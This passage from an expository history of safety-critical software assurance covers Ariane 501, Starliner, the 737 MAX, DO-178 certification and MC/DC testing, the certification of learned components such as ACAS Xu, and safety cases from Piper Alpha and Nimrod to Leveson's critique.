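A full simulation of the flight could have revealed the fault. Engineers had planned to include the real inertial units in their simulation, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because the units had already passed their own tests. The Board accepted the technical arguments for this decision but thought it risky to assume that those tests, or the record on Ariane 4, had validated the units for a new rocket.

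The Board traced the decision to shut down the processor to a habit of planning only for random hardware failures, where switching to a spare is sensible. It recommended that engineers presume software faulty until they had shown it to be correct. It also wanted reviewers to examine the substance of each argument, not just confirm that someone had done the checks.

### Starliner's wrong clock

NASA supervised Boeing's Starliner capsule much less closely than it had supervised the Shuttle's software, and trusted Boeing, as an experienced contractor, to do more of the checking itself. When Starliner first flew, without a crew, in December 2019, Boeing was already under scrutiny for the software of its 737 MAX airliner, which regulators had grounded after two crashes.

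Boeing's Starliner capsule took its mission time from the rocket about 11 hours before launch and got the wrong value, as NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020) explains. Because of this error, the capsule missed its planned orbit and did not have enough fuel left to reach the International Space Station.

Boeing's engineers then searched the code while the capsule was still in orbit and found another error. The program had the wrong settings for some thrusters on the service module, which separates from the capsule before landing. Without a correction, the module could have hit the capsule. Aviation Week's *Starliner Gives Boeing A Hard Lesson In How Not To Verify Software* quotes Paul Hill, a member of NASA's safety panel, warning of "the potential for catastrophic spacecraft failure". Boeing corrected the error, and the capsule landed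 safely on 22 December.

Boeing had tested the mission in segments but never run it from beginning to end, which surprised members of the safety panel, according to *Boeing defends Starliner space capsule ground tests after problematic debut flight*. Tests of separate segments can miss a timing error, because testers may start the segment after launch with the correct time when the previous segment would have given the capsule the wrong one.

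A joint team from NASA and Boeing made 80 recommendations. One, IPS News reported, was to run a full rehearsal before every flight with as much of the real flight hardware as possible. The Ariane board had recommended almost the same thing 24 years earlier. NASA said the team also found organisational problems in Boeing's work. Boeing had a fixed-price contract and repeated the flight at its own expense. The second capsule docked with the station on 21 May 2022. The public evidence on Starliner is thinner than on the other three cases because it consists mostly of NASA's summaries and press reports.

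### What the failures had in common

| | Therac-25 | Advanced Automation System | Ariane 501 | Starliner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Sale of a finished product | Cost-plus-incentive for much of the software | Several levels of contractors under CNES | Fixed price |
| Customer's expertise | Physicists could measure the beam but had no access to the code | The FAA knew air traffic control but had few people monitoring the software | Experienced space agencies | NASA had the expertise but was less involved |
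| Requirements | Poorly documented | Changed repeatedly | Left out the new rocket's trajectory | Known faults were mainly in the code |
| Testing | Mostly of the whole machine, little of its parts | Short runs at partial load | Full simulations without the real inertial units | In segments, with no complete run |
| Independence | No outside software review required before sale | Weak monitoring by the FAA | Outside experts took part in reviews but missed the fault | Joint review after the flight |

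The clearest pattern is that people relied on past success after circumstances had changed. AECL reused code from machines with protective hardware, Ariane's engineers reused a unit from a slower rocket, and NASA trusted Boeing's experience. The Advanced Automation System fits least well, because its main trouble was that the FAA kept changing what it wanted from a system unlike any it had bought before.

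Full rehearsals would probably have caught the faults in Starliner's clock and Ariane 5, but they are not enough on their own. AECL tested the complete Therac-25, but its testers apparently never edited a prescription fast enough to trigger the fault. Independent review has limits too, since outside experts took part in Ariane's reviews and missed the false assumption. The four projects' contracts show no obvious pattern.

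These four cases were chosen because they failed, so they cannot show what causes failure. Even if most failed projects skipped a full rehearsal, that would be evidence of a cause only if successful projects skipped it less often, and none of these four succeeded. Some of the same weaknesses occurred in projects that did succeed. The Shuttle's requirements also kept changing, and its software went far over budget. Hindsight also makes the missing check look more obvious than it was. The Ariane board noted that reviews on such a large programme successfully deal with thousands of potential failures.

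Comparisons within a single case are stronger evidence. The Therac-20 shows what the Tyler error did when protective hardware was present. After the Ariane accident, engineers ran the inertial software in a simulation with the real flight's trajectory, and it failed in the same way. These comparisons give good reason to believe the explanations of those accidents, but they do not show how many accidents a general rule about interlocks or simulations would prevent. Estimating that would take detailed records from many comparable projects, both successes and failures. Leveson and Turner found that such records are hard to get because companies that fear lawsuits or lost business are reluctant to disclose even the details of serious mistakes.

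## Certifying airliner software, from 1982 to learned components in 2026

AECL could sell the Therac-25 without any outside review of its software. Airliner manufacturers have had less freedom since 1982, when RTCA, a US non-profit, published DO-178, a standard for writing and checking aircraft software. Manufacturers and regulators write RTCA's standards together. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, publishes the text of DO-178 under the name ED-12.

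The FAA's guidance of 1982 encouraged engineers to calculate how likely each failure was, but nobody could do this for software. DO-178 instead called for more care where a failure would do more harm. Its first edition sorted functions into critical, essential and non-essential. A revision in 1985 introduced three software levels, and DO-178B replaced these in 1992 with five levels and a list of objectives. The current edition, DO-178C of December 2011, keeps most of the earlier text, clarifies some wording and adds supplements on newer methods, including formal verification. The FAA accepts it as one way to comply with the aviation rules and allows companies to propose others.

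### How the severity of a failure sets the work

Engineers first work out what would happen to the aeroplane, its crew and its passengers if a function stopped or malfunctioned. The severity of that outcome sets the software's level.

| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
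| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to some people, or an overloaded crew | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: much less safety margin or much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work, or inconvenience | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

An objective is a result that the developer must be able to show, by a method of the developer's choosing, such as code that complies with its design. At level C, tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both ways. Level A adds only two objectives to those of level B. One is a stricter coverage criterion for tests, and the other deals with machine code that the compiler added and that nobody can trace to the source code. But 12 more objectives require independence at level A than at level B.

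Independence here means that the person who checks an item did not write it. The checker can be a colleague on the same team, so the rule requires less separation than there was on the Shuttle, where a separate group did the verification, or on Minuteman, where a separate organisation examined the software.

The standard also requires two-way tracing between requirements, code and tests. Thrust reversers, for example, redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aeroplane after landing. A hypothetical requirement lets them deploy only if the pilot has pulled the lever and the left or right main wheels are on the ground. Designers turn this into low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. These might specify which sensors to read and how long a wheel signal must last before it counts. Every low-level requirement is linked up to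 the requirement it serves and down to its code and tests.

A reviewer follows the links down to find requirements that nobody implemented or tested, and up to find code that doesn't trace to any requirement. On Ariane 5, tracing the alignment function up to the new rocket's needs might have led someone to ask why it kept running after lift-off. Designers sometimes have to add a low-level requirement that has no parent. They must report it to the safety engineers, who check whether it creates a hazard.

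All this evidence supports an application to certify an aircraft. In the United States, airliners must comply with Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations (Sovero 2026, *Aircraft Certification*). The authority reviews the software at several stages, starting with the plans. A supplier can obtain a separate approval for a piece of equipment such as a cockpit display, but someone still has to show that it is safe in the aircraft that will carry it. The same program might be level C in one aircraft and level A in another.

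### Four tests for "A and (B or C)"

The stricter criterion at level A is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Programmers build decisions from conditions that are each true or false. The thrust reverser decision is "A and (B or C)", where A means that the pilot has pulled the lever, B that the left wheels are on the ground, and C that the right wheels are. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the result by itself. Four are enough:

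| Test | A: lever pulled | B: left wheels down | C: right wheels down | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the result changes. The same is true of tests 1 and 3 for B, and of tests 3 and 4 for C.

Level B would require only two tests of this decision, one with each result, and tests 1 and 2 would be enough. If a programmer forgot about the right wheels and wrote "A and B", the code would pass both tests but fail test 4. Trying every combination would take only eight tests here, but a decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations. MC/DC can often be met with one more test than there are conditions, which is 11 for a decision that size.

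The smaller set of tests can miss a fatal mistake even when it achieves full coverage. Suppose the programmer leaves out the brackets and writes "A and B or C". Most programming languages work out "and" before "or", so the computer reads this as "(A and B) or C", and the reversers deploy whenever the right wheels seem to be on the ground. A stuck sensor could deploy them in the air. Yet the faulty code gives the right answer in all four tests, and the tests achieve full MC/DC on it. If test 2 had only the right wheels down instead of only the left, the set would still meet the criterion and would catch the error.

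DO-178 deals with this by having testers write their tests from the requirements. A tester who starts from the rule that the reversers must never deploy without the lever would probably try landing with all the wheels down and the lever untouched, and that test would expose the missing brackets. Coverage then measures how much of the logic the tests missed, though even full coverage does not show that the logic is right.

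### Company employees who act for the regulator

The FAA has never had enough engineers to examine every calculation and test report for an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to do so on its behalf. These employees review the evidence of compliance with a particular rule and can approve it as an FAA engineer would. The FAA decides which matters to delegate and is supposed to keep the novel and most critical ones.

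For decades the FAA appointed these people individually. Under a later scheme, which Boeing joined in 2009, it authorised a unit within a company, and the company chose the unit's members. By the mid-2010s Boeing's unit had roughly 1,500 members, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

Delegating approval to employees of the firm that designed a new flight control system saves money and also uses the people who usually know most about it. But an employee who approves a colleague's work for the government still depends on the company for pay and promotion. Even if the checker is independent of the author, as DO-178 requires, both are under pressure to meet the company's delivery date.

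### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the obvious test of Bloomfield and Rushby's claim that failed verification has caused no modern aircraft accident. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in all. On both flights, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

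The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to lift the nose in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal tail. In Boeing's first design, it acted only when both the g-force and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) were high, and it could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

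Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". A "catastrophic" rating would have prevented Boeing from relying on one sensor, because no single fault may cause a disaster. The lower rating depended on pilots recognising and correcting the problem within about four seconds. Boeing checked this in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor fault. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and made the instruments disagree, so the crews had to interpret several alarms at once. Investigators for the House of Representatives later found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic.

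As far as anyone has shown, MCAS did what its specification called for. More testing against that specification would have confirmed that it pushed the nose down when one sensor reported a high angle. Bloomfield and Rushby call the crashes a typical but egregious case of unsafe requirements, since nobody had dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. The mistakes began with assumptions about pilots and sensors (step 1 of the engineering process) and continued through the hazard analysis, the safety requirements and their validation (steps 3 to 5). A wrong hazard rating is particularly damaging under DO-178 because the rating also determines how much care everyone else must take.

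The FAA had delegated approval of the relevant safety assessment to Boeing, which made the mistakes harder to catch. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. Key FAA engineers told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known about the increase to 2.5 degrees. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents with delegated authority said they had felt undue pressure. Congress changed the law in 2020 to require the FAA to approve each member of a company unit with delegated authority.

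One software error in the MAX fits less well with Bloomfield and Rushby's claim of "no accident due to failed verification". The MAX was supposed to warn its crew when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the error meant that the warning worked only on aeroplanes whose buyers had paid for an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and put off the correction. The software did not meet a requirement, so this was a failure of verification. Indonesia's investigators listed the missing warning among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, because the warning might have led mechanics to the faulty sensor after the previous flight. Its absence did not cause the crash, so whether this case contradicts the claim depends on whether "due to" includes contributing factors.

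In August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 pitched up without a command after leaving Perth because a software fault let it use data from an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier. The crew landed safely, so this near miss does not count as an accident.

### Whether the process explains the record

Even with these exceptions, the record is very good. Airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, so those with software in critical functions have probably flown about a billion hours. Under the earlier formula for tests without failures, a billion hours without a crash caused by a coding error would show, with 99 per cent confidence, that the average rate is below about 4.6 such crashes per billion hours. That limit is close to the rate the authorities want, and it covers all of an aeroplane's software together. But it applies to an average over many programs, which engineers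 corrected as incidents revealed faults, whereas a new program has no flying hours of its own.

*Software for Dependable Systems*, a 2007 National Research Council report, objected that nobody had shown why following a standard like DO-178B should produce the reliability people attributed to it. The standard controls how developers work, and there is no accepted way to calculate from that work a failure rate of one in a billion hours. DO-178B itself did not allow engineers to treat a software level as a failure rate. The report called for developers to state explicitly what they claimed about a system and to give the evidence for it.

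A study of the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aeroplane, gives the objection some support. Britain's Ministry of Defence had the aircraft's software analysed after its developers had written it to DO-178B. Andy German of the defence company QinetiQ reported in 2003 that level A and level B programs did not differ significantly in their rate of anomalies. If MC/DC and the additional independent checks had been removing many faults, level A programs should have had a lower rate. But the study covered only one aircraft, and most such anomalies are harmless, so it could have missed a difference in dangerous faults.

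Leveson and a colleague, Arnaud Dupuy, found better evidence for MC/DC in 2000. They applied it to a small scientific satellite's attitude-control software, which had already been through functional testing, and the additional tests exposed important errors. Their result does not directly conflict with German's, because MC/DC can find errors in a program that has had ordinary testing and still add little to one that has had to meet nearly 70 other objectives.

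Defenders of the process can also reply that its purpose is to give confidence that the software contains no dangerous faults, and that it was never meant to produce a failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference, described earlier, can then combine that confidence with a fleet's flying experience to predict how safe its next flights will be. Airlines take delivery of a new type gradually, so the early flights put few people at risk while they build up evidence for the later ones. This explains quite well how caution and experience could work together, but it does not answer the committee's question, because somebody still has to justify the initial confidence.

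Michael Holloway of NASA tried to fill in the missing argument by writing out the safety case he thought DO-178C implied. This method can show why each objective is there but cannot measure how much each contributes.

Factors outside the standard may also have contributed to the good record. Aircraft makers change their designs slowly, investigators publish the causes of accidents, and pilots can often cope when automation fails. All large manufacturers follow DO-178 or something very like it, so there is no comparison group. The evidence supports keeping the whole arrangement, but it is much less useful for deciding which parts could be safely removed, which matters when a new kind of software cannot satisfy some of the standard's objectives.

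### A component learned from data

Machine learning is a way of developing software in which an algorithm adjusts the numbers in a program until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. The result is often a neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of simple arithmetic controlled by numbers called weights.

Aircraft collision avoidance is a well-studied example. Older systems follow rules that engineers wrote for particular kinds of encounter. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, notes that the newer ACAS X family instead uses weighted risk models, which it attributes to machine learning. More precisely, an optimisation program takes a model of how aircraft move, calculates a penalty for every possible piece of advice in every situation, and stores the results in large tables.

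ACAS Xu is the version for uncrewed aircraft, and its tables for turning manoeuvres took up more than two gigabytes, too much for many of the computers such aircraft carry. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the tables in about a thousandth of the space. Each network takes five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. Six layers of 50 units connect the inputs to the outputs. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up and replaces a negative total with zero.

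One of these networks contains about 13,300 numbers. Under DO-178C, a reviewer should be able to trace each one to a low-level requirement, but nobody wrote such requirements. The training algorithm chose all the numbers together, and each affects the advice in many encounters. The FAA describes the links between requirements and implementation as "broken" for such components. Engineers can still trace from the network to the code that runs it, since that code is ordinary arithmetic. They can show that the aircraft computes the network correctly, but they can't tell from the numbers whether the network gives good advice.

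Code coverage also means much less for a neural network. The program for an ACAS Xu network consists of loops that multiply and add, and one kind of decision, whether a total is below zero. A single encounter runs every statement and normally makes some of the 300 totals positive and others negative, so the decision comes out both ways. Because the decision has only one condition, that is enough for full MC/DC. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer say more generally in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can give 100 per cent coverage of a neural network.

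A tester could instead count the patterns of positive and negative units, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) possible patterns. Although many of these can never occur, nobody could test even a tiny fraction of the rest.

Formal verification does better on networks this small. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, a tool that can prove statements about every input in a given range. One such statement is that if another aircraft is nearby, straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises flying on without a turn. Reluplex proved several such properties, found an input that violated another, and in some cases ran out of time. The proofs cover only the properties people chose, which describe only parts of what the network does, and they assume exact numbers, while aircraft computers round them. Frontier models are also many millions of times larger than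 these networks.

ACAS Xu is also an unusually easy case because the original tables define what the network should do in each situation they cover. In 2021, researchers from Airbus and other organisations proposed a hybrid that relied on this. The aircraft would use a network wherever they had proved its advice acceptable and fall back on the original table everywhere else. A network that recognises runways in camera images has no such table. Its designers can specify that it must find the runway, but they cannot list the pixels that make up every runway in every kind of weather.

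The FAA included a question about guards on its research list. If a simple backup can guarantee safe behaviour, why not use it all the time? For ACAS Xu, the reason is memory. In other cases, the simple system may be safe but inefficient, for example because it turns the aircraft away far too often. An applicant without a good answer probably does not need the learned component.

### What the draft rules ask for instead

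The FAA accepts on its *Technical Discipline* page for machine learning that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) agree on much of what should replace the parts of traditional assurance that don't work for machine learning. EASA calls the replacement learning assurance, and it moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data.

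Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, summarise EASA's guidance. Developers must define the conditions in which a learned component will operate and show that their data cover those conditions without important gaps. They must record how they collected and labelled the data and how they trained each version, so that an auditor can trace a fault to its source. They then test the trained model on separate data and give a numerical limit on how much worse it might perform on inputs it has never seen. Finally, they must show that moving the model from the training computers to the aircraft did not degrade it.

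Much of this resembles the older process, with data in place of low-level requirements. The hardest part is the numerical limit, which means little unless the test data represent real flying. Tests of conventional software depend on the same assumption.

The FAA and NASA are also studying an approach in which developers would argue for three properties instead of meeting a long list of objectives. These are that the developers understood what the system should do (intent), that it does this (correctness), and that anything else it does is harmless (innocuity). The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. Upward tracing used to provide much of the evidence for innocuity by exposing code without a purpose, but reviewers have nothing comparable to trace in a neural network.

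### Where the rules stood in late 2026

By late 2026 the aviation industry still had no finished standard for machine learning. SAE International, a US engineering society, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019. Its first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), set out what such a standard would need. The standard will appear as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, reports that a first ballot in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments and that the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. The committee missed that date, and in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

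The 2025 draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also stops at level C, so developers cannot use it for software that their hazard analysis places at level A or B. The committee presents this limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. The limit also falls near the boundary of what testing can demonstrate. A major failure, the kind that leads to level C, is allowed no more than about once in 100,000 hours. Showing this with 99 per cent confidence takes about 460,000 failure-free hours, which 1,000 simulators could complete in less than three weeks. A hazardous failure must be a hundred times rarer, so the same simulators would need more than five years. Both estimates assume that the simulators are realistic.

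EASA started with general rules. On 10 November 2025, it published a proposal on AI trustworthiness for public comment, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes it as a response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards those specific requirements. EASA had yet to publish its responses to the comments on the first proposal. It has meanwhile considered early applications case by case, but has said it will not at first accept learned components at levels A or B.

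The FAA preferred to start with real projects. One of the earliest was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude and replaces a slower conventional calculation. The pilot can ignore the recommendation, so the function is only level D. Collins described the network, its training data, its operating conditions and its test results, and the FAA agreed in writing on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The project gave both sides practice with the new kinds of evidence at little risk, but it is less useful as a guide to approving a network that a pilot cannot overrule.

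The FAA scheduled one or more papers on settled uses of machine learning for early 2026 but gave no date for general guidance. It thought internationally agreed methods for the most critical learned components might be possible between 2027 and 2029. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, concludes that assurance methods and certification processes still need significant advances.

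Learned components could control small drones years before regulators let them control aircraft carrying passengers. The FAA says level D may be enough for small drones even when a failure could mean losing control of the aircraft, because a falling drone endangers far fewer people than an airliner.

Neither regulator is close to approving a component that keeps learning in service, and the FAA gives such systems a lower priority. If a model stops learning before it flies, the FAA lets manufacturers collect data in service and train a better version. But every new version has to go through safety assurance again, and the time that takes limits how often manufacturers can update the model.

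## Safety cases: written arguments that a system is safe enough, 1965–2024

DO-178 lists objectives for aircraft software developers to meet. British regulators of nuclear plants, chemical works, oil platforms and railways instead required each operator to explain in writing why its own installation was safe enough to run, and then judged the explanation.

### Why regulators stopped listing precautions

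In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in Northumberland and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later a new law required at least two outlets from every seam. *The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996) contrasted this with the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant, which followed a badly designed modification and killed 28 people. One rule could fix the danger at Hartley because every mine shared it. At Flixborough several faults had coincided, and the next disaster would probably come from a different combination of faults at a different plant.

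Detailed rules also accumulate. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens counted 30 Acts and 500 sets of regulations on safety at work, and recommended that new regulations state objectives wherever practicable. Cullen, a Scottish judge, saw advantages in both approaches. Specific rules tell people what the law expects and make breaches easy to detect, but they go out of date, cannot cover every contingency, and may weaken the operator's own sense of responsibility. In his lecture slides *Safety Cases* (2011), Tim Kelly added that developers know more about their products than regulators do, and that prescriptive rules often come without the reasons behind them. Without those reasons, it is hard to tell whether a rule still makes sense for a new technology.

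Prescriptive rules had worked well in some cases. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a paper by an official in Australia's offshore safety section, describes British regulations of 1965 that required an appointed person to test every safety device on a power press after its tools were set and before anyone used it. Many people credited these rules, together with active inspectors, with a dramatic fall in accidents. Power presses, however, are much more alike than oil platforms are.

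### From reactors to military aircraft

*UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, in Nuclear Engineering International, traces Britain's nuclear inspectorate and its first Nuclear Installations Act to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, when Parliament passed the Act under which nuclear plants are still licensed. Today the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches conditions to each licence that require an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and a periodic review of that case. Sizewell B's operator had to meet the licensing system's requirements before it could use the plant's protection software.

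Chemical plants came next, in 1984. Their operators had to submit safety cases to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, which could demand improvements but did not formally approve the cases.

These arrangements did not cover the offshore oil industry in July 1988, when explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 men. Cullen led the public inquiry and recommended a stricter version for the industry. Under regulations of 1992, nobody could operate an installation until HSE had accepted its safety case, and operators could be prosecuted for departing from the procedures they wrote in their own safety cases. Similar regulations covered the railways from 1994, and the Ministry of Defence required safety cases for military aircraft from September 2002.

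An operator has to show that it has reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means spending more where the danger is greater, but it does not have to promise zero risk. Wilkinson thought the system worked only if operators wrote their own safety cases, involved their workforce, and expected a competent, independent regulator to challenge them and, if necessary, stop the operation.

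### A case for one hazard

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three main parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a test result. An argument is the reasoning that connects evidence or smaller claims to a larger claim. Most cases also record the context in which the claims are supposed to hold and the assumptions behind them.

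Suppose that an aircraft maker has to argue that its altitude-hold autopilot will not put the aeroplane into a dive. With invented details, this part of the case might look like this:

```
CLAIM 1: In cruise, the autopilot will not cause a dangerous dive.
|   Context: one type of airliner, above 20,000 feet, two trained pilots.
|   Argument: the guard blocks large nose-down commands, and the
|   crew correct slow descents.
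|
+-- CLAIM 2: The guard disconnects the autopilot before a large
|   command can move the tail too far.
|       Evidence: a proof of the guard's code; 500 bench tests.
|       Assumption: the guard's limit suits every cruising speed.
|
+-- CLAIM 3: The crew notice a slow descent and take over in time.
        Evidence: simulator trials in which all 40 crews recovered.
        Assumption: the altitude warning works.
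```

The context matters because the same evidence would not support a claim about a landing approach. The assumptions are statements the maker relies on without offering evidence here, so someone has to check them elsewhere. Engineers often draw such trees in a standard format called Goal Structuring Notation. A real case has to deal with every significant hazard, and some charts are several yards long.

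### Starting with the design

Feakins and colleagues criticise safety cases for AI models for starting too late. They stress that a case should begin with the design and continue until decommissioning. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and the final tests are only part of the justification for calling it safe.

Starting the safety case early also makes it easier to change the design in response. If the maker in the example realises early that the altitude warning needs its own sensor, it can alter a drawing. Once the aircraft is built, the same discovery means an expensive redesign, and the maker may be tempted to explain the problem away. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, the judge Charles Haddon-Cave (2017) used Kelly's term for the resulting document, the "apologetic safety case".

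Wilkinson considered the process of preparing a case more valuable than the document. One offshore operator, expecting the new regulations, moved its living quarters to a separate structure at the end of a 70-metre bridge, a length based on the predicted effects of a burst pipe on the main platform. Another operator, preparing the case for a 1970s platform, found long stretches of pressure-relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million on modifications.

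Later changes can undermine a safety case that was sound when engineers wrote it. Equipment ages, operators use it more heavily, and modifications invalidate the case's assumptions. Decommissioning brings different hazards; at a nuclear plant, for example, workers may have to dismantle protective equipment while radioactive material is still there.

### Nimrod XV230

The best-known failure of a safety case did not involve software. On 2 September 2006, XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

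The danger had built up over decades. The original manufacturer installed a hot-air duct close to fuel pipes in about 1969, its successor extended the hot ducting in about 1979, and the aircraft received permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. The ducts could reach 400 degrees, and the compartment had no fire-suppression system. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and touched the hot duct.

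A safety case should have exposed this. According to a passage of the review that the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes, the Nimrod's took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost over £400,000. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence project team did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave describes what happened:

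1. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct, was both.
2. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open.
3. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task. It did not read the reports carefully, but signed off the work. QinetiQ also signed it off, without having read any of the reports.
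4. The project team then assessed the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable".

In November 2004 a hot duct had burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been taken as a warning. He said the safety case became a paperwork exercise because people generally assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. Thirty years without such a fire was weaker evidence than it seemed. By Littlewood and Strigini's reckoning, it would give roughly even odds of another 30 years without one if nothing changed, but the Nimrod had acquired the refuelling equipment, it was older, and the RAF was using it more heavily.

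All three of Wilkinson's conditions were missing. The ministry had contracted out much of the case, and the independent adviser did not challenge it. The flight and maintenance crews had no part in writing it, and very few of them knew it existed. The project team was also under pressure. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes a target to cut the logistics organisation's costs by 20 per cent. It also describes a 1998 report warning that the Nimrod force had too few resources for its work. Officials dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

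Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the equipment produced huge documents that gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether people had followed the procedure, but not whether the argument was any good. Cullen had heard much the same criticisms of railway safety cases while investigating the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash in London.

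Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted the armed forces to write short, plain ones themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", to stress that they were meant to manage risk, not to assume safety. In a December 2009 statement on the *Nimrod Review*, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry later considered and rejected risk cases.

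### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, whose studies of steam boilers and the Therac-25 appear earlier, thinks the problem is the method as well as how people use it. A team asked to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this confirmation bias first among her objections and notes that they closely match Haddon-Cave's findings. In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she also describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety and spend little time making the system safe.

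The bias may spread to the regulator. As Andrew Rae summarised this part of her argument on a system-safety mailing list, regulators who read a case may adopt its writers' mindset when they should be acting as adversaries. Hobbs (2015) went further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, saying researchers had shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias.

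In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Ladkin (2014) answered Rae by asking why the company engineers who approve designs for the FAA did not suffer badly from the same bias. The flawed safety assessment of the 737 MAX suggests that they sometimes do. But it also supports part of Ladkin's point, because the FAA does not run a British-style safety-case regime. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another contributor to the list knew companies that presented the same material to aviation authorities and safety-case regulators, and saw no systematic bias in how assessors treated it.

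Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases because they rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write them only at the end of development. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. It probably affects any assurance process in which the developer supplies the evidence. A safety case has the added disadvantage of starting from the desired conclusion, but it also sets out the reasoning so that opponents can attack it.

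### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield was among the first to propose structured safety cases, but he and Rushby share much of Leveson's worry. They call complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards in assurance. Their response is Assurance 2.0, a stricter method that requires the writers of a case to keep looking for reasons it might be wrong.

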